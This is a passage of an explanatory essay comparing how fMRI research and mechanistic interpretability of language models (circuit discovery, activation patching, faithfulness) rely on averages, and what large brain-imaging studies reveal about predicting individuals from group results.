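# Averages and individuals in brain imaging and in neural network interpretability

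## How brain imaging and interpretability compute averages

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity from outside the skull. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which researchers measure and disable parts of a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Both fields mostly report averages. Imaging studies average over the people scanned, and interpretability studies average over the texts fed to the network.

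Imaging studies of thousands of people have found effects that hold across a population but are of little use for describing any one person in it. Interpretability researchers often average over hundreds of input texts and present the result as the mechanism a network uses for a task. Whether the brain imaging findings are a warning for interpretability depends first on what each field averages and what it concludes from the average.

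### From a scan to a group map

An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygenation, not the firing of neurons. Active brain tissue uses more energy, and fresh oxygenated blood flows in. Deoxygenated blood suppresses the scanner's signal and oxygenated blood does not, so the signal rises. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) therefore calls the signal an indirect measure of neuronal activity. According to *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (Lindquist, 2008), the signal only begins to rise about two seconds after neural activity starts, and it peaks five to eight seconds after the activity peaks.

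The scanner divides the brain into boxes called voxels, typically 3 by 3 by 5 millimetres. One image of 64 × 64 × 30 voxels takes about two seconds to acquire, and an experiment yields between 100 and 2,000 images. Each participant contributes roughly 100,000 time series, one per voxel. When Lindquist wrote, a study usually had 10 to 40 participants.

Making a map out of this takes two rounds of statistics. In the first round the analyst works on one participant at a time. The participant has alternated between a task and a baseline condition, and a regression estimates, voxel by voxel, how far the signal follows the task. *Portfolio Decisions and Brain Reactions via the CEAD method* (2020), an fMRI study of investment choices, gives the usual form:

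Yⱼ = Xβⱼ + eⱼ

Here Yⱼ is the time series in voxel j, X encodes the timing of the task, eⱼ is noise, and βⱼ is the size of the response. The second round takes the participants' β values for the same voxel as its data. The common test, which *Random threshold for linear model selection, revisited* (2010) describes, is a t-statistic in each voxel for the mean effect in the group. In its simplest version, with M participants:

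tⱼ = (mean of βⱼ over participants) / (standard deviation of βⱼ / √M)

The group activation map shows in colour the voxels whose t exceeds a threshold. Brains differ in size and shape, so the analyst has to establish which voxels correspond across people. Before comparing people, software warps every brain onto a standard template, and Lindquist notes that this blurs the group data.

A coloured voxel means that the average response differs from zero by more than the spread between participants would explain, which can happen even if some participants did not respond. Suppose 20 participants have a mean β of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Then t is about 2.2, which passes the usual 5% threshold for a single test (real maps involve 100,000 tests and need a stricter threshold). If the values follow a bell curve, about three people in ten have a β below zero. The spread comes partly from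 measurement noise and partly from real differences between people, and the map alone does not separate the two.

### Association studies

A brain-wide association study uses the differences between people that a group map averages away, correlating a brain measure with a trait or behaviour across individuals. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) formally defined the term in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* to distinguish such work from other neuroimaging. In their main analysis, they measured the thickness of the cortex at many points in 3,928 children, and how closely the signals of pairs of brain regions rose and fell together while the children lay at rest. They then correlated these measures with 41 measures of demographics, cognition and mental health.

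A group map tests whether the mean of a brain measure across participants differs from zero. An association study tests whether people with a higher brain measure also have higher test scores. Adding the same amount to everyone's brain measure changes the mean but not the correlation. If a region responds equally strongly in every participant, it shows up clearly in a group map, but an association study can't find a correlation with test scores because the response doesn't vary between people.

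The same scans can be used to make group maps and to study correlations with behaviour. In a second dataset, Marek and colleagues correlated 86 measures of task activation, the kind of data used to make group maps, with 39 measures of behaviour. The median neuroimaging study has about 25 participants, which suits classical mapping, but the correlations with behaviour were so weak that detecting them reliably takes thousands.

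Researchers distinguish between-person comparisons, which compare different people, from within-person comparisons, which compare moments or trials in the same person. An association study makes only between-person comparisons. A group map starts by comparing task with baseline within each person, then averages the results across people.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Much of this research began on GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. An MLP block processes each position separately and consists of many simple units called neurons. Heads, blocks and neurons are all components,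 meaning parts that researchers can measure or disable separately.

The components pass information through a shared channel, the residual stream. As Li and Subramani (2026) describe in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, every head and block takes the stream's current contents as input and adds its output back. Because the outputs are added together, any component can directly influence any later one, even several layers on. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small subset of these components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a given behaviour.

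The most familiar behaviour in this literature is indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Here "Mary" is the right continuation. A model can get this right by outputting the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, which are sentence patterns with slots, and filled the slots from a list of 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, so each template generates many prompts. The task is the relation between input and output that all the prompts are meant to test.

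The measure of performance was the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token, and the logit difference is the logit of the right name, "Mary", minus the logit of the wrong name, "John". At zero, the two names are equally likely. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, a difference at which the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. It ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of the prompts.

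Wang and colleagues then traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, largely by hand. Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". Name mover heads copy whatever name they attend to, so they copy "Mary" to the output.

### Patching, ablation and attribution scores

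Findings of this kind rest on interventions, and the basic one is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original sentence, and the researcher stores the output of every component. The corrupted run uses a sentence that differs only in the detail that decides the answer: if the second half reads "Mary gave an apple to", the right answer becomes "John". The patched run repeats the corrupted sentence, except that one component receives its stored output from the clean run. If the prediction swings back towards "Mary", that component carried information that matters for the answer. With LD for the logit difference, the size of the swing is:

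patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run −2, the effect is 0.25, where 1 would be full restoration. Zhang and Nanda averaged their results for this task over 500 prompts.

In ablation, the researcher leaves the sentence intact, disables a component and observes what stops working. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, because zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never normally receive. They instead replaced the output with its average over a set of sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes whatever varies with the names and keeps whatever is constant. They had to compute that average separately for each template, because the fifth word, for example, may be a verb in one template and a name in another.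 So the analysis can involve an average before anyone averages the results. Another option is to insert the value that the component has on a corrupted prompt.

Testing 32,491 connections one at a time is slow, and larger models have far more of them. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. The estimate is an attribution score. For a connection from component u to component v on a prompt x, edge attribution patching, which Hanna and colleagues explain and improve on, computes:

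s(u→v, x) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(x)

The first factor is the difference between u's output on the corrupted prompt and its output on the clean one. The second is the gradient, which measures how steeply the model's error on the task, L, changes when the input to v changes. Their product approximates how much damage corrupting this one connection would do. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every connection. The approximation fails where the gradient is near zero at the clean prompt but a larger change in the input would affect the error, so Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over five points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Their variant, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, is now commonly used.

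### The standard recipe for finding a circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, set out the procedure that most circuit studies share. The researcher assembles n prompts that represent a task and computes the attribution score of every connection e on every prompt. Averaging over the prompts gives each connection a single number:

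s̄(e) = (1/n) × [s(e, x₁) + s(e, x₂) + … + s(e, xₙ)]

Researchers then rank the connections by this number and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%, on prompts held back for testing. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85% with one or two per cent of the connections. They ranked by absolute value because some connections matter by pushing against the right answer. If researchers average before dropping the sign, a connection that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half has a mean of zero and falls to the bottom of the ranking.

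What comes out is an averaged circuit. The measure of how well it reproduces the model is faithfulness. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit C and compares what remains with the full model G and with an "empty" model, in which the ablation covers everything:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means that it performs only as well as the empty one. Values can fall outside this range, for example when a circuit outperforms the full model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), from which later work took the formula, defines m as the mean of the performance measure over the whole dataset. Faithfulness is therefore a ratio of averages, not the average of the ratios on single prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 2 on two prompts and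 the empty model has 0 on both. A circuit that gives 8 and 0 has a faithfulness of exactly 1, although it overshoots on the first prompt and recovers nothing on the second. Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap between the model's mean logit difference and the circuit's. For their circuit of 26 heads the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's mean, a figure that is often repeated.

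To compare two circuits A and B by their contents, researchers use the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = (number of elements in both) / (number of elements in either)

Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. Hanna and colleagues showed that circuits can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still be less faithful than others. Overlap also depends a good deal on the attribution method. When Li and Subramani ran two methods on the same tasks and models, the two methods' circuits had a mean overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 between circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks.

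The recipe is closer to the group map than to the association study. Both the recipe and the group map take a mean over many cases and keep the places where it is large. But the group map divides the mean by a measure of its spread, while the recipe, as Rai and colleagues describe it, ranks connections by the mean alone. The recipe includes nothing like an association study. An equivalent would correlate two quantities across prompts or across models, such as a component's attribution score and the damage caused by ablating it.

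Rai and colleagues also point out that the procedure returns one circuit for any set of prompts, so it assumes a single mechanism per task without checking for one. Other methods combine prompts later or not at all. Li and Subramani first form a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, from the components with the highest scores on that prompt, and then keep the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit from a single run on a single prompt, with no corrupted prompt for comparison. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head involved, it removes contributions from earlier components, the most influential first, until the head no longer attends to the word in question. The removed contributions become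 the circuit's connections, and the procedure repeats from there back towards the input. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, these per-prompt circuits have 85 nodes and 154 connections on average.

### What could count as an individual

In brain imaging, the individual is clearly the person being scanned. But in interpretability it could be any of several things, because studies average over several things, often at once. The arithmetic example in the table comes from a standard set of tests for circuit-finding methods that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in *MIB* (2025).

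| Averaged over | Example | Nearest counterpart in brain imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Zhang and Nanda average patching effects over 500 prompts | One trial, or one person |
| Templates | Mueller and colleagues phrase each arithmetic problem in six ways | A version of the stimulus, or a subgroup of people |
| Tasks | Li and Subramani compare the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the mean damage from ablating five other tasks' circuits | A different experiment |
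| Model instances | Li and Subramani average the overlap between circuits over five models | One person |

Some of these averages use values that already combine several measurements. Marks and colleagues add up a component's effects over the positions in a text before averaging over texts. Mueller and colleagues combine faithfulness values over circuit sizes ranging from a thousandth of the connections to all of them.

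Tasks are the weakest counterpart to individual people. A person who does a memory test and then a reading test is still one person, so averaging over the two tests makes it less clear what is being measured but doesn't combine different individuals. Templates are groups of prompts, so they can correspond to a subgroup of people, such as an age group, but hardly to a single member.

The remaining candidates for the counterpart of a person in a scanner are model instances and prompts, and each matches a different feature of people. Each person has a brain that developed separately from everyone else's. The counterpart in this respect is the model instance, the network that results from one training run. (Copies of it have identical weights and count as the same instance.) On this reading, a prompt corresponds to a trial, one of the many moments that a first-round analysis combines within one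 person. But people are also the units that a group map averages over and to which readers are tempted to apply the result. The circuit recipe usually runs on one model at a time and averages over prompts, so prompts fill both roles there.

The five models in Li and Subramani are a population only in a loose sense. They come from three families and differ in size, and two are instruction-tuned versions of two others. Several networks with the same design and training data, but different random starting points, would more closely resemble a sample of people.

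### Two inferences

Since there are two candidates for the individual, there are two inferences that might go wrong, and they need separate tests.

The first inference goes from an average to one prompt in the same model. For example, a researcher with an averaged circuit for indirect object identification concludes that the model used this circuit when it completed the sentence about Mary, John and the apple. This conclusion requires that the task's prompts share a mechanism and that a component's average score be a fair guide to what the component does on that prompt. In brain imaging, the equivalent step is from a group map to one participant if prompts correspond to people, or from a participant's average response to one moment in the scanner if prompts correspond to trials.

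The other inference goes from one model to another. Wang and colleagues defend it by comparison with biology, where work on model organisms yields discoveries that are valuable beyond the species studied. They expect a detailed account of one task in one network to describe phenomena that are likely to occur more widely. This inference need not involve an average over prompts. Even a complete and correct account of how GPT-2 small processes every prompt would leave open whether another network does the same thing.

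Either inference can fail while the other holds. One network might use a single mechanism on every prompt of a task while a network from another training run uses a different one. Or two networks might share the same mechanisms and use each one on its own subset of prompts. The averaged circuit from one network would then match the average from the other, but it would misdescribe how both networks process single prompts.

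## What large brain-imaging studies found about predicting individuals

Brain-wide association studies, which compare people with each other, usually had few participants and often reported correlations above 0.2. Marek and colleagues checked whether correlations that large also appeared in three datasets with about 50,000 people in total.

| Dataset | People | Ages | Resting scan per person | Reliability of connectivity |
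|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study | 11,874 | 9–10 | 20 minutes | 0.48 |
| Human Connectome Project | 1,200 | 22–35 | 60 minutes | 0.79 |
| UK Biobank | 35,735 | 40–69 | 6 minutes | 0.39 |

Connectivity is how closely two brain regions' signals rise and fall together while a person is at rest. Its reliability is how well two halves of the same person's scan agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

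In their main analysis, Marek and colleagues computed about 11 million correlations between brain measures and behaviour, using data from 3,928 children in the ABCD Study whose scans contained little head movement. The median absolute correlation was 0.01. The top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that held up in a separate set of children was 0.16. Adjusting for family income, ethnicity and similar factors made the strongest correlations smaller.

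The weak correlations weren't peculiar to children or to one type of scanner. With 900 people from each dataset, the top 1% of correlations between connectivity and cognitive ability began at 0.11 in the ABCD Study, 0.12 in the Human Connectome Project and 0.09 in the UK Biobank. (These are higher than 0.06 because correlations scatter more in smaller samples.)

In 844 young adults, activity in an attention network during a memory task had a much larger correlation with cognitive ability, at 0.34. But people with higher cognitive ability also did better at the task, so the correlation may partly reflect task performance. When Marek and colleagues removed the part of cognitive ability that task accuracy could account for, the correlation fell to 0.14.

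### Why small samples exaggerate

If the true correlation is close to zero, the correlation in a random sample of n people typically differs from it by about 1/√n. With 25 people, the size of a typical imaging study, that is 0.2. Marek and colleagues found by repeated sampling that 99% of correlations from samples this size fall within 0.52 of the true value. Two teams that each scan 25 people from the same population can therefore find correlations of opposite sign.

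Because researchers mostly publish significant results, this scatter makes published correlations too large on average. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to pass the usual 5% threshold. If the true correlation is 0.16, any study that detects it will report at least about 2.5 times the true value.

Even with 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were at least twice as large as they should have been. Significant findings replicated in a second sample of the same size about 5% of the time when each sample had fewer than 500 people, and 25% of the time when each had 1,964. A stricter significance threshold, the standard protection against false positives, makes the exaggeration worse because only the most inflated correlations pass it. With the stricter threshold, a study needs 9,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06.

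Group maps don't have this problem, so the same study of 25 people can give a sound average and a worthless correlation.

### What a correlation of 0.16 means for one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in people's scores that one measure accounts for. For a correlation of 0.16, that share is about 2.6%.

Another way to put it is to pick two people at random and guess that the one with the higher brain measure also has the higher test score. If both measures follow bell curves, the chance of being right is:

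P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.16 this gives 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A third way is to predict the score itself. On a scale like that of IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, guessing the average for everybody gives a typical error of 15 points. Using the brain measure reduces the error to 15 × √(1 − r²), or 14.8 points.

| Relationship | r | Variance explained | Two people ranked correctly | Typical error in points |
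|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the top 1% of correlations began | 0.06 | 0.4% | 52% | 15.0 |
| Largest single correlation that replicated | 0.16 | 2.6% | 55% | 14.8 |
| Best prediction from many connections together | 0.39 | 15% | 63% | 13.8 |
| A cognitive test and a repeat of the same test | 0.90 | 81% | 86% | 6.5 |

The third row comes from multivariate models, which combine many brain measures into one prediction instead of testing each separately. Marek and colleagues used them to predict crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary) and reached a correlation of 0.39 in children the model had not seen. That is far better than any single connection, but the model is still wrong about more than one pair of children in three. The last row uses the reliability of the cognitive test, 0.90, to show roughly how strong a correlation is needed to place one person with any precision.

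### The dispute over multivariate models

The main published objection also concerned multivariate models. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (BWAS stands for "brain-wide association studies"), Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) accepted that single correlations need large samples. But they argued that Marek and colleagues had overstated the problem with multivariate models by measuring a model's fit on the people used to build it. A model with many adjustable weights will fit chance patterns in its own sample. Spisak and colleagues showed that measuring fit this way gives a correlation of about 0.5 even after the scores are randomly shuffled among the participants.

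The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which researchers build the model on part of the sample, test it on the rest, and rotate until everyone has been in the test group. On average, this eliminated the inflation. Spisak and colleagues then worked out how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of replication. In the Human Connectome Project, 75 to 500 people were enough for five of six characteristics, which included cognitive ability and age. With Marek and colleagues' prediction method, fewer than 500 were enough for three of the six. Spisak and colleagues cautioned that they had tested few characteristics, using a high-quality dataset of young adults from a single scanner.

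Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, who wrote the original paper, ran the same code on the ABCD Study, which covers 21 sites and a more varied population (*Reply to*, 2023). Of their 64 analyses of cognition and mental health, 31% replicated with 1,000 people, 14% with 500 and none with 75. The strongest, which linked connectivity to cognitive ability, replicated with a few hundred people, but its accuracy was about 40% lower than in the Human Connectome Project. The researchers also disputed the charge about inflation, arguing that their replication figures had always come from people outside the training sample. In their view, cross-validation added a second test of the same kind and did not improve the predictions.

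Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues have the stronger case on how far the small sample sizes generalise, since only the dataset and the range of characteristics changed, while the method stayed the same. Spisak and colleagues are right that the required sample depends on the strength of the effect, and Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues don't deny that some effects replicate in smaller samples. But the dispute is about replication, and a relationship can replicate reliably while being of little use for predicting any one person. By Spisak and colleagues' own calculation, a model that explains 1% of the variance has an 80% chance of replicating with 801 people. Such a model would rank 53% of pairs of people correctly.

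### Noisy measurement and longer scans

Some of the weakness comes from the measurements. Suppose a person's connectivity is stable but each scan adds random error. The errors increase the spread of the measured values without making them go together any more closely with test scores, so the correlation shrinks. Reliability can be written as the true variance between people divided by the measured variance, which gives the attenuation formula:

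observed r = true r × √(reliability of the brain measure × reliability of the test)

In the ABCD Study, connectivity has a reliability of 0.48. If a cognitive test has a reliability of 0.90, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is 0.66. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.16 by 0.66 gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.24. This is a rough illustration, since single connections differ in reliability. Perfect measurement would raise the variance explained from 2.6% to about 6%, and the share of correctly ranked pairs from 55% to 58%.

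Noise explains part of the result, but removing it wouldn't make a weak relationship strong. It explains even less for cortical thickness. Marek and colleagues cite a reliability above 0.96 for that measure, yet it generally correlated with behaviour more weakly than connectivity did.

Scanning each person for longer reduces the noise in measurements of their connectivity. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, measured how much this improves predictions of 76 characteristics in nine datasets. They varied the number of people used to train a model, N, and the scan time per person, T. They found that accuracy depends on two sources of uncertainty, one that shrinks in proportion to 1/N and another that shrinks in proportion to 1/(N × T). The second depends on both because more people improve the estimate of the model's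 weights and more minutes improve the estimate of each person's connectivity. A formula with these two terms explained 89% of the variation in accuracy.

For scans of up to about 20 minutes, scanning each person for longer can largely substitute for scanning more people. Beyond that, extra scan time brings diminishing returns. In the Human Connectome Project, a model trained on 200 people with 14 minutes of scanning each predicted overall cognitive ability with a correlation of 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised the correlation to 0.45, while scanning the original 200 for 58 minutes each raised it only to 0.40.

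Longer scans often save money, however, because recruiting and testing each extra participant is expensive. Ooi and colleagues found that 30-minute scans were the most economical on average, costing 22% less than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) stress in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that researchers can change more than sample size and scan time.

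One exception was a questionnaire measure of aggression, for which scanning more people consistently improved prediction but scanning each person for longer did not. Ooi and colleagues suspected that the relationship between connectivity and some traits changes during a session, perhaps as people become drowsy. Their formula fitted better when they shuffled the order of each person's scanning runs, which supports that explanation. Averaging over more minutes reduces random error, but it can also blend different states of the same person.

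### Prefrontal activity and emotion regulation

In all these studies, researchers searched the whole brain for measures that correlate with behaviour. A stricter approach is to start with a region that group maps already link to an ability and test whether people with more activity there are better at it. In *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026) did this for cognitive reappraisal, changing how one thinks about a situation to change how it feels.

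In a typical experiment, participants look at unpleasant pictures. On some trials they just look, and on others they reappraise, for instance by imagining that an injured person will recover. When researchers compare the two kinds of trial within each person and average the results across people, they repeatedly find more activity during reappraisal in prefrontal regions associated with control, and often less in the amygdala, a deep structure that responds to emotionally important events. Many researchers inferred that people with more prefrontal activity regulate their emotions better.

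The consortium combined 40 datasets with up to 2,175 people, while the median study in an earlier review had 25. It used three common measures of how well a person reappraises: questionnaires, the drop in negative feeling participants reported during the task, and the drop in amygdala activity. The measures were almost uncorrelated. The drop in reported negative feeling correlated with the drop in amygdala activity at 0.08, and questionnaire scores correlated with these two measures at 0.05 and 0.01, respectively.

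Prefrontal activity also did not show the expected relationship with the questionnaires, reported feelings or the amygdala measure. For both the questionnaires and reported feelings, the correlations with average activity in the two networks associated with regulation were no larger than about 0.03. For the questionnaires, the analysis had a 96% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. The amygdala measure correlated with activity in the two networks at 0.29 and 0.24, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. People with more prefrontal activity during reappraisal also had more amygdala activity.

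Sicorello and colleagues propose that this happens because some people's scans show larger responses throughout the brain. In a separate reappraisal dataset of 33 people, they divided the brain into 489 regions and correlated the responses of every pair of regions across participants. The average correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.37 across 18 studies of negative emotion, pain and cognitive control. Since fMRI measures blood oxygenation, differences in blood vessels could produce such a pattern without any difference in how people regulate emotions. Subtracting one condition from another did not remove the pattern.

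The task is also poorly suited to comparing people. In two samples of about 180 people each, only 7–8% of the variation in reported feelings was between people, and the rest was within the same person from one picture to the next. For activity in the regulation networks, 56–62% of the variation was between people. The researchers were therefore trying to match feelings that vary mostly within people to a brain signal that varies mostly between them, and much of the variation in that signal may be unrelated to emotion.

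The average prefrontal response also calls for some caution. In the four largest studies, with 730 people, activity in the regulation networks rose by 0.37 standard deviations during reappraisal. Without one outlying dataset, the rise was only 0.08. The same networks also became more active when people looked at unpleasant pictures without trying to regulate their emotions, so their activity isn't specific to regulation.

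Prefrontal regions may still play a part in reappraisal. Sicorello and colleagues still consider them possible targets for brain stimulation, because a region can implement reappraisal in everyone without determining who is good at it. Their participants were healthy volunteers, and a sample that included people with severe symptoms might show larger differences. The result also concerns how strongly regions respond, and other measures may predict individual differences better. Wang, Janet and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns*, linked success at regulation to activation patterns across the whole brain in two datasets of 358 and 263 people.

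### People whom the models get wrong

A weak correlation could mean that a model is slightly wrong about everyone, or that it works for most people and fails badly for others. In *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022) examined which people such models failed for.

One study trained models to use a person's brain connectivity to classify their score on a cognitive test as high or low. For each participant, the researchers trained a model on other people, classified the participant's score, and repeated this 100 times with different training samples. In a dataset from Yale, the models did better than chance on 14 of 16 tests, with an average accuracy of 68% using the best scanning condition for each test.

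Most people were nearly always classified correctly, and a smaller group nearly always incorrectly. Random errors would have misclassified each person about half the time. The same people tended to be misclassified whichever scan Greene and colleagues used, and on tests that measured similar abilities. The pattern also appeared in the Human Connectome Project and in a dataset from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

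In the Yale sample, participants with more education tended to score higher, and the models often misclassified people with much education and low scores, or little education and high scores. The errors followed a similar pattern for age, race and head movement. The models weren't given participants' race, yet they often classified high-scoring participants from racialised groups as low scorers, and low-scoring white participants as high scorers. Greene and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a stereotypical profile of a high scorer, which mixes cognitive ability with social and clinical characteristics. In most cases, connectivity was still related to the test score after they controlled for those characteristics, so the models hadn't learned only the profile.

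Greene and colleagues also reversed the models, so that connections that had counted towards a high score now counted towards a low one. They tested reversed models from one dataset on the misclassified people in another. The models classified these people correctly 64% of the time between the Yale and UCLA datasets, and 76% of the time between the Yale and Human Connectome Project datasets. They take this to mean that the relationship between brain connections and score is reversed in these people.

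That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The only possible answers are high and low, so reversing a model that is consistently wrong about someone makes it right about that person. And if models from two datasets are similar, they will tend to misclassify the same people. The link with education, age and race is better evidence, because selecting misclassified people does not by itself create that link. It also fits a finding, cited by Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, that models trained on white Americans worked poorly for African Americans, and vice versa.

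### Psychiatric averages that differ between sites

The group averages discussed so far have mostly held up, and the problems have been in predicting individuals. In psychiatric imaging, even the averages can fail to replicate. Monash University's *Monash study reveals decades of psychiatric brain imaging research has failed to replicate* describes a study led by Trang Cao at the university and published in July 2026. The team analysed more than 6,000 scans from 25 studies at 59 sites, covering schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, autism, depression and bipolar disorder. For each site, they mapped the average differences in cortical thickness and grey matter volume between people with and without a diagnosis, then measured how similar the maps from different sites were.

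Maps of Alzheimer's disease agreed well, which shows that the method can find a consistent pattern where one exists. Maps of the five psychiatric conditions agreed much less. *Neuropsychiatric MRI brain signatures fail reproducibility test* (Barker, 2026) reports that differences in age, sex and scanners didn't explain the inconsistency. When the team simulated larger studies, maps of schizophrenia became as consistent as those of Alzheimer's disease with more than 200 participants. Maps of the other conditions did not, but few of their datasets had more than 150 people, so it is unclear whether much larger samples would help.

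Cao suggests that a diagnosis such as depression may cover people whose symptoms come from different changes in the brain. If so, the average for depression depends on who is in the sample, and it may not describe any of them well. But maps would also disagree between sites if the effect were small in everyone, so low agreement alone can't show which explanation is right. *Gray matter correlates of childhood maltreatment lack replicability* found that the largest association in any region explained only 0.7% of the variance, and that significant regions almost never overlapped between cohorts.

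### Small effects, noise and shared mechanisms

The phrase "failure to predict individuals", often used to summarize such findings, covers at least three problems, and averaging plays a different role in each.

Averaging doesn't usually cause small effects, which are weak relationships between a brain measure and behaviour. Effects look smaller in studies of thousands because those studies accurately measure relationships that studies of 25 people exaggerate. But averaging can weaken a relationship when the sample combines people in whom it differs. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 in 70% of people and −0.4 in the other 30%, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The correlation in the whole sample is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16, which describes neither group. Greene and colleagues' results suggest that such mixtures occur, but don't show how much they contribute to the generally weak relationships.

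Measurement noise comes from the scanner, the person's movements and short scan times. Averaging reduces it. Scanning people for longer improves the estimate for each person. Adding more people improves the estimate of the group mean but not the measurement of those already in the study, so a clean group map can rest on poor data about every individual in it.

The remaining problem is that a region can matter to everyone without explaining how people differ. Write person i's response as:

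βᵢ = μ + dᵢ

Here μ is the mean response, which a group map tests, and dᵢ is person i's departure from it, which an association study compares with behaviour. Of the three problems, this is the only one that averaging creates directly, because averaging cancels the dᵢ and so removes the differences a researcher would need to predict how people differ. If the dᵢ are small, the average still describes each person accurately, but it can't be used to tell them apart. In the emotion regulation data, people's responses differed a good deal, but the differences were not associated with success.

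These studies mostly failed to predict stable traits, such as intelligence or skill at regulating emotions, by comparing people with each other. Predicting changes within a person works much better. Spisak and colleagues cite models built on as few as 20 people that detect states such as physical pain, with large effects in more than 600 people from 20 other studies. Sicorello and colleagues note that brain activity tracks a person's feelings from trial to trial far better than it tracks differences between people. Researchers can also map a person's brain precisely by scanning that person repeatedly.

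Correlations with traits also don't show whether a group map accurately describes a particular participant's brain activity. A region might do the same job in everyone, or different people might use different regions to reach the same result, and the correlation could be near zero in either case. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to compare the average with each person's own responses.

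## The view that an average cannot be read as an individual's mechanism

Many psychologists and some neuroscientists argue that researchers should not apply a group result to the group's members without checking it in the members themselves. They reason that a mechanism, such as whatever lets a person stop a movement, operates inside that person from one moment to the next, while an average over people, or a correlation between them, measures something else. The two may agree, but scanning more people can't show that they do, because it only makes the group result more precise. "There is no such thing as an average brain," says Vinod Menon, a professor of psychiatry at Stanford, in *Group averages obscure how an individual’s brain controls behavior* (Digitale, 2026).

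### Learning curves that describe no learner

The psychologist William Estes raised the problem in 1956 for learning curves. Suppose five people practise a task. Each gets every answer wrong until they find the solution, and every answer right from then on. If one person finds it on each of trials 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the group's success rate climbs from 20% on trial 2 to 100% on trial 10. With more people, the curve becomes smooth and looks like gradual learning, although nobody learned gradually.

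Averaging can also change the mathematical form of a curve. In exponential learning, a person's error rate falls by the same proportion on every trial. Suppose one person's errors halve each time and another's fall by 10%. If both start at the same level, their average error rate falls by 30% on the first step but by only about 10% on the eleventh, because by then the fast learner makes almost no errors. The proportional drop in the average shrinks over time, even though it stays constant for each person. Psychologists have long disputed whether learning follows an exponential function or a power function, in which the proportional drop does shrink. According to *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, an extensive simulation study in 2001 found that averaging curves of various shapes tends to produce something close to a power function. A power function in group data is therefore weak evidence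 about how any one person learns.

An average can misrepresent people even when they all work the same way. In an example from the Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent*, five people of different ability make more errors as problems get harder. Their error rates rise equally steeply, but the average curve doesn't look like any of theirs. Shifting the five curves into alignment before averaging them would recover the shape they share.

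Estes did not conclude that psychologists should give up averages. One person's data are noisy, and a theory fitted to them can describe the noise. Half a century later, Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, treated the choice between individual and averaged data as a trade-off between two risks.

### Homogeneity and stationarity

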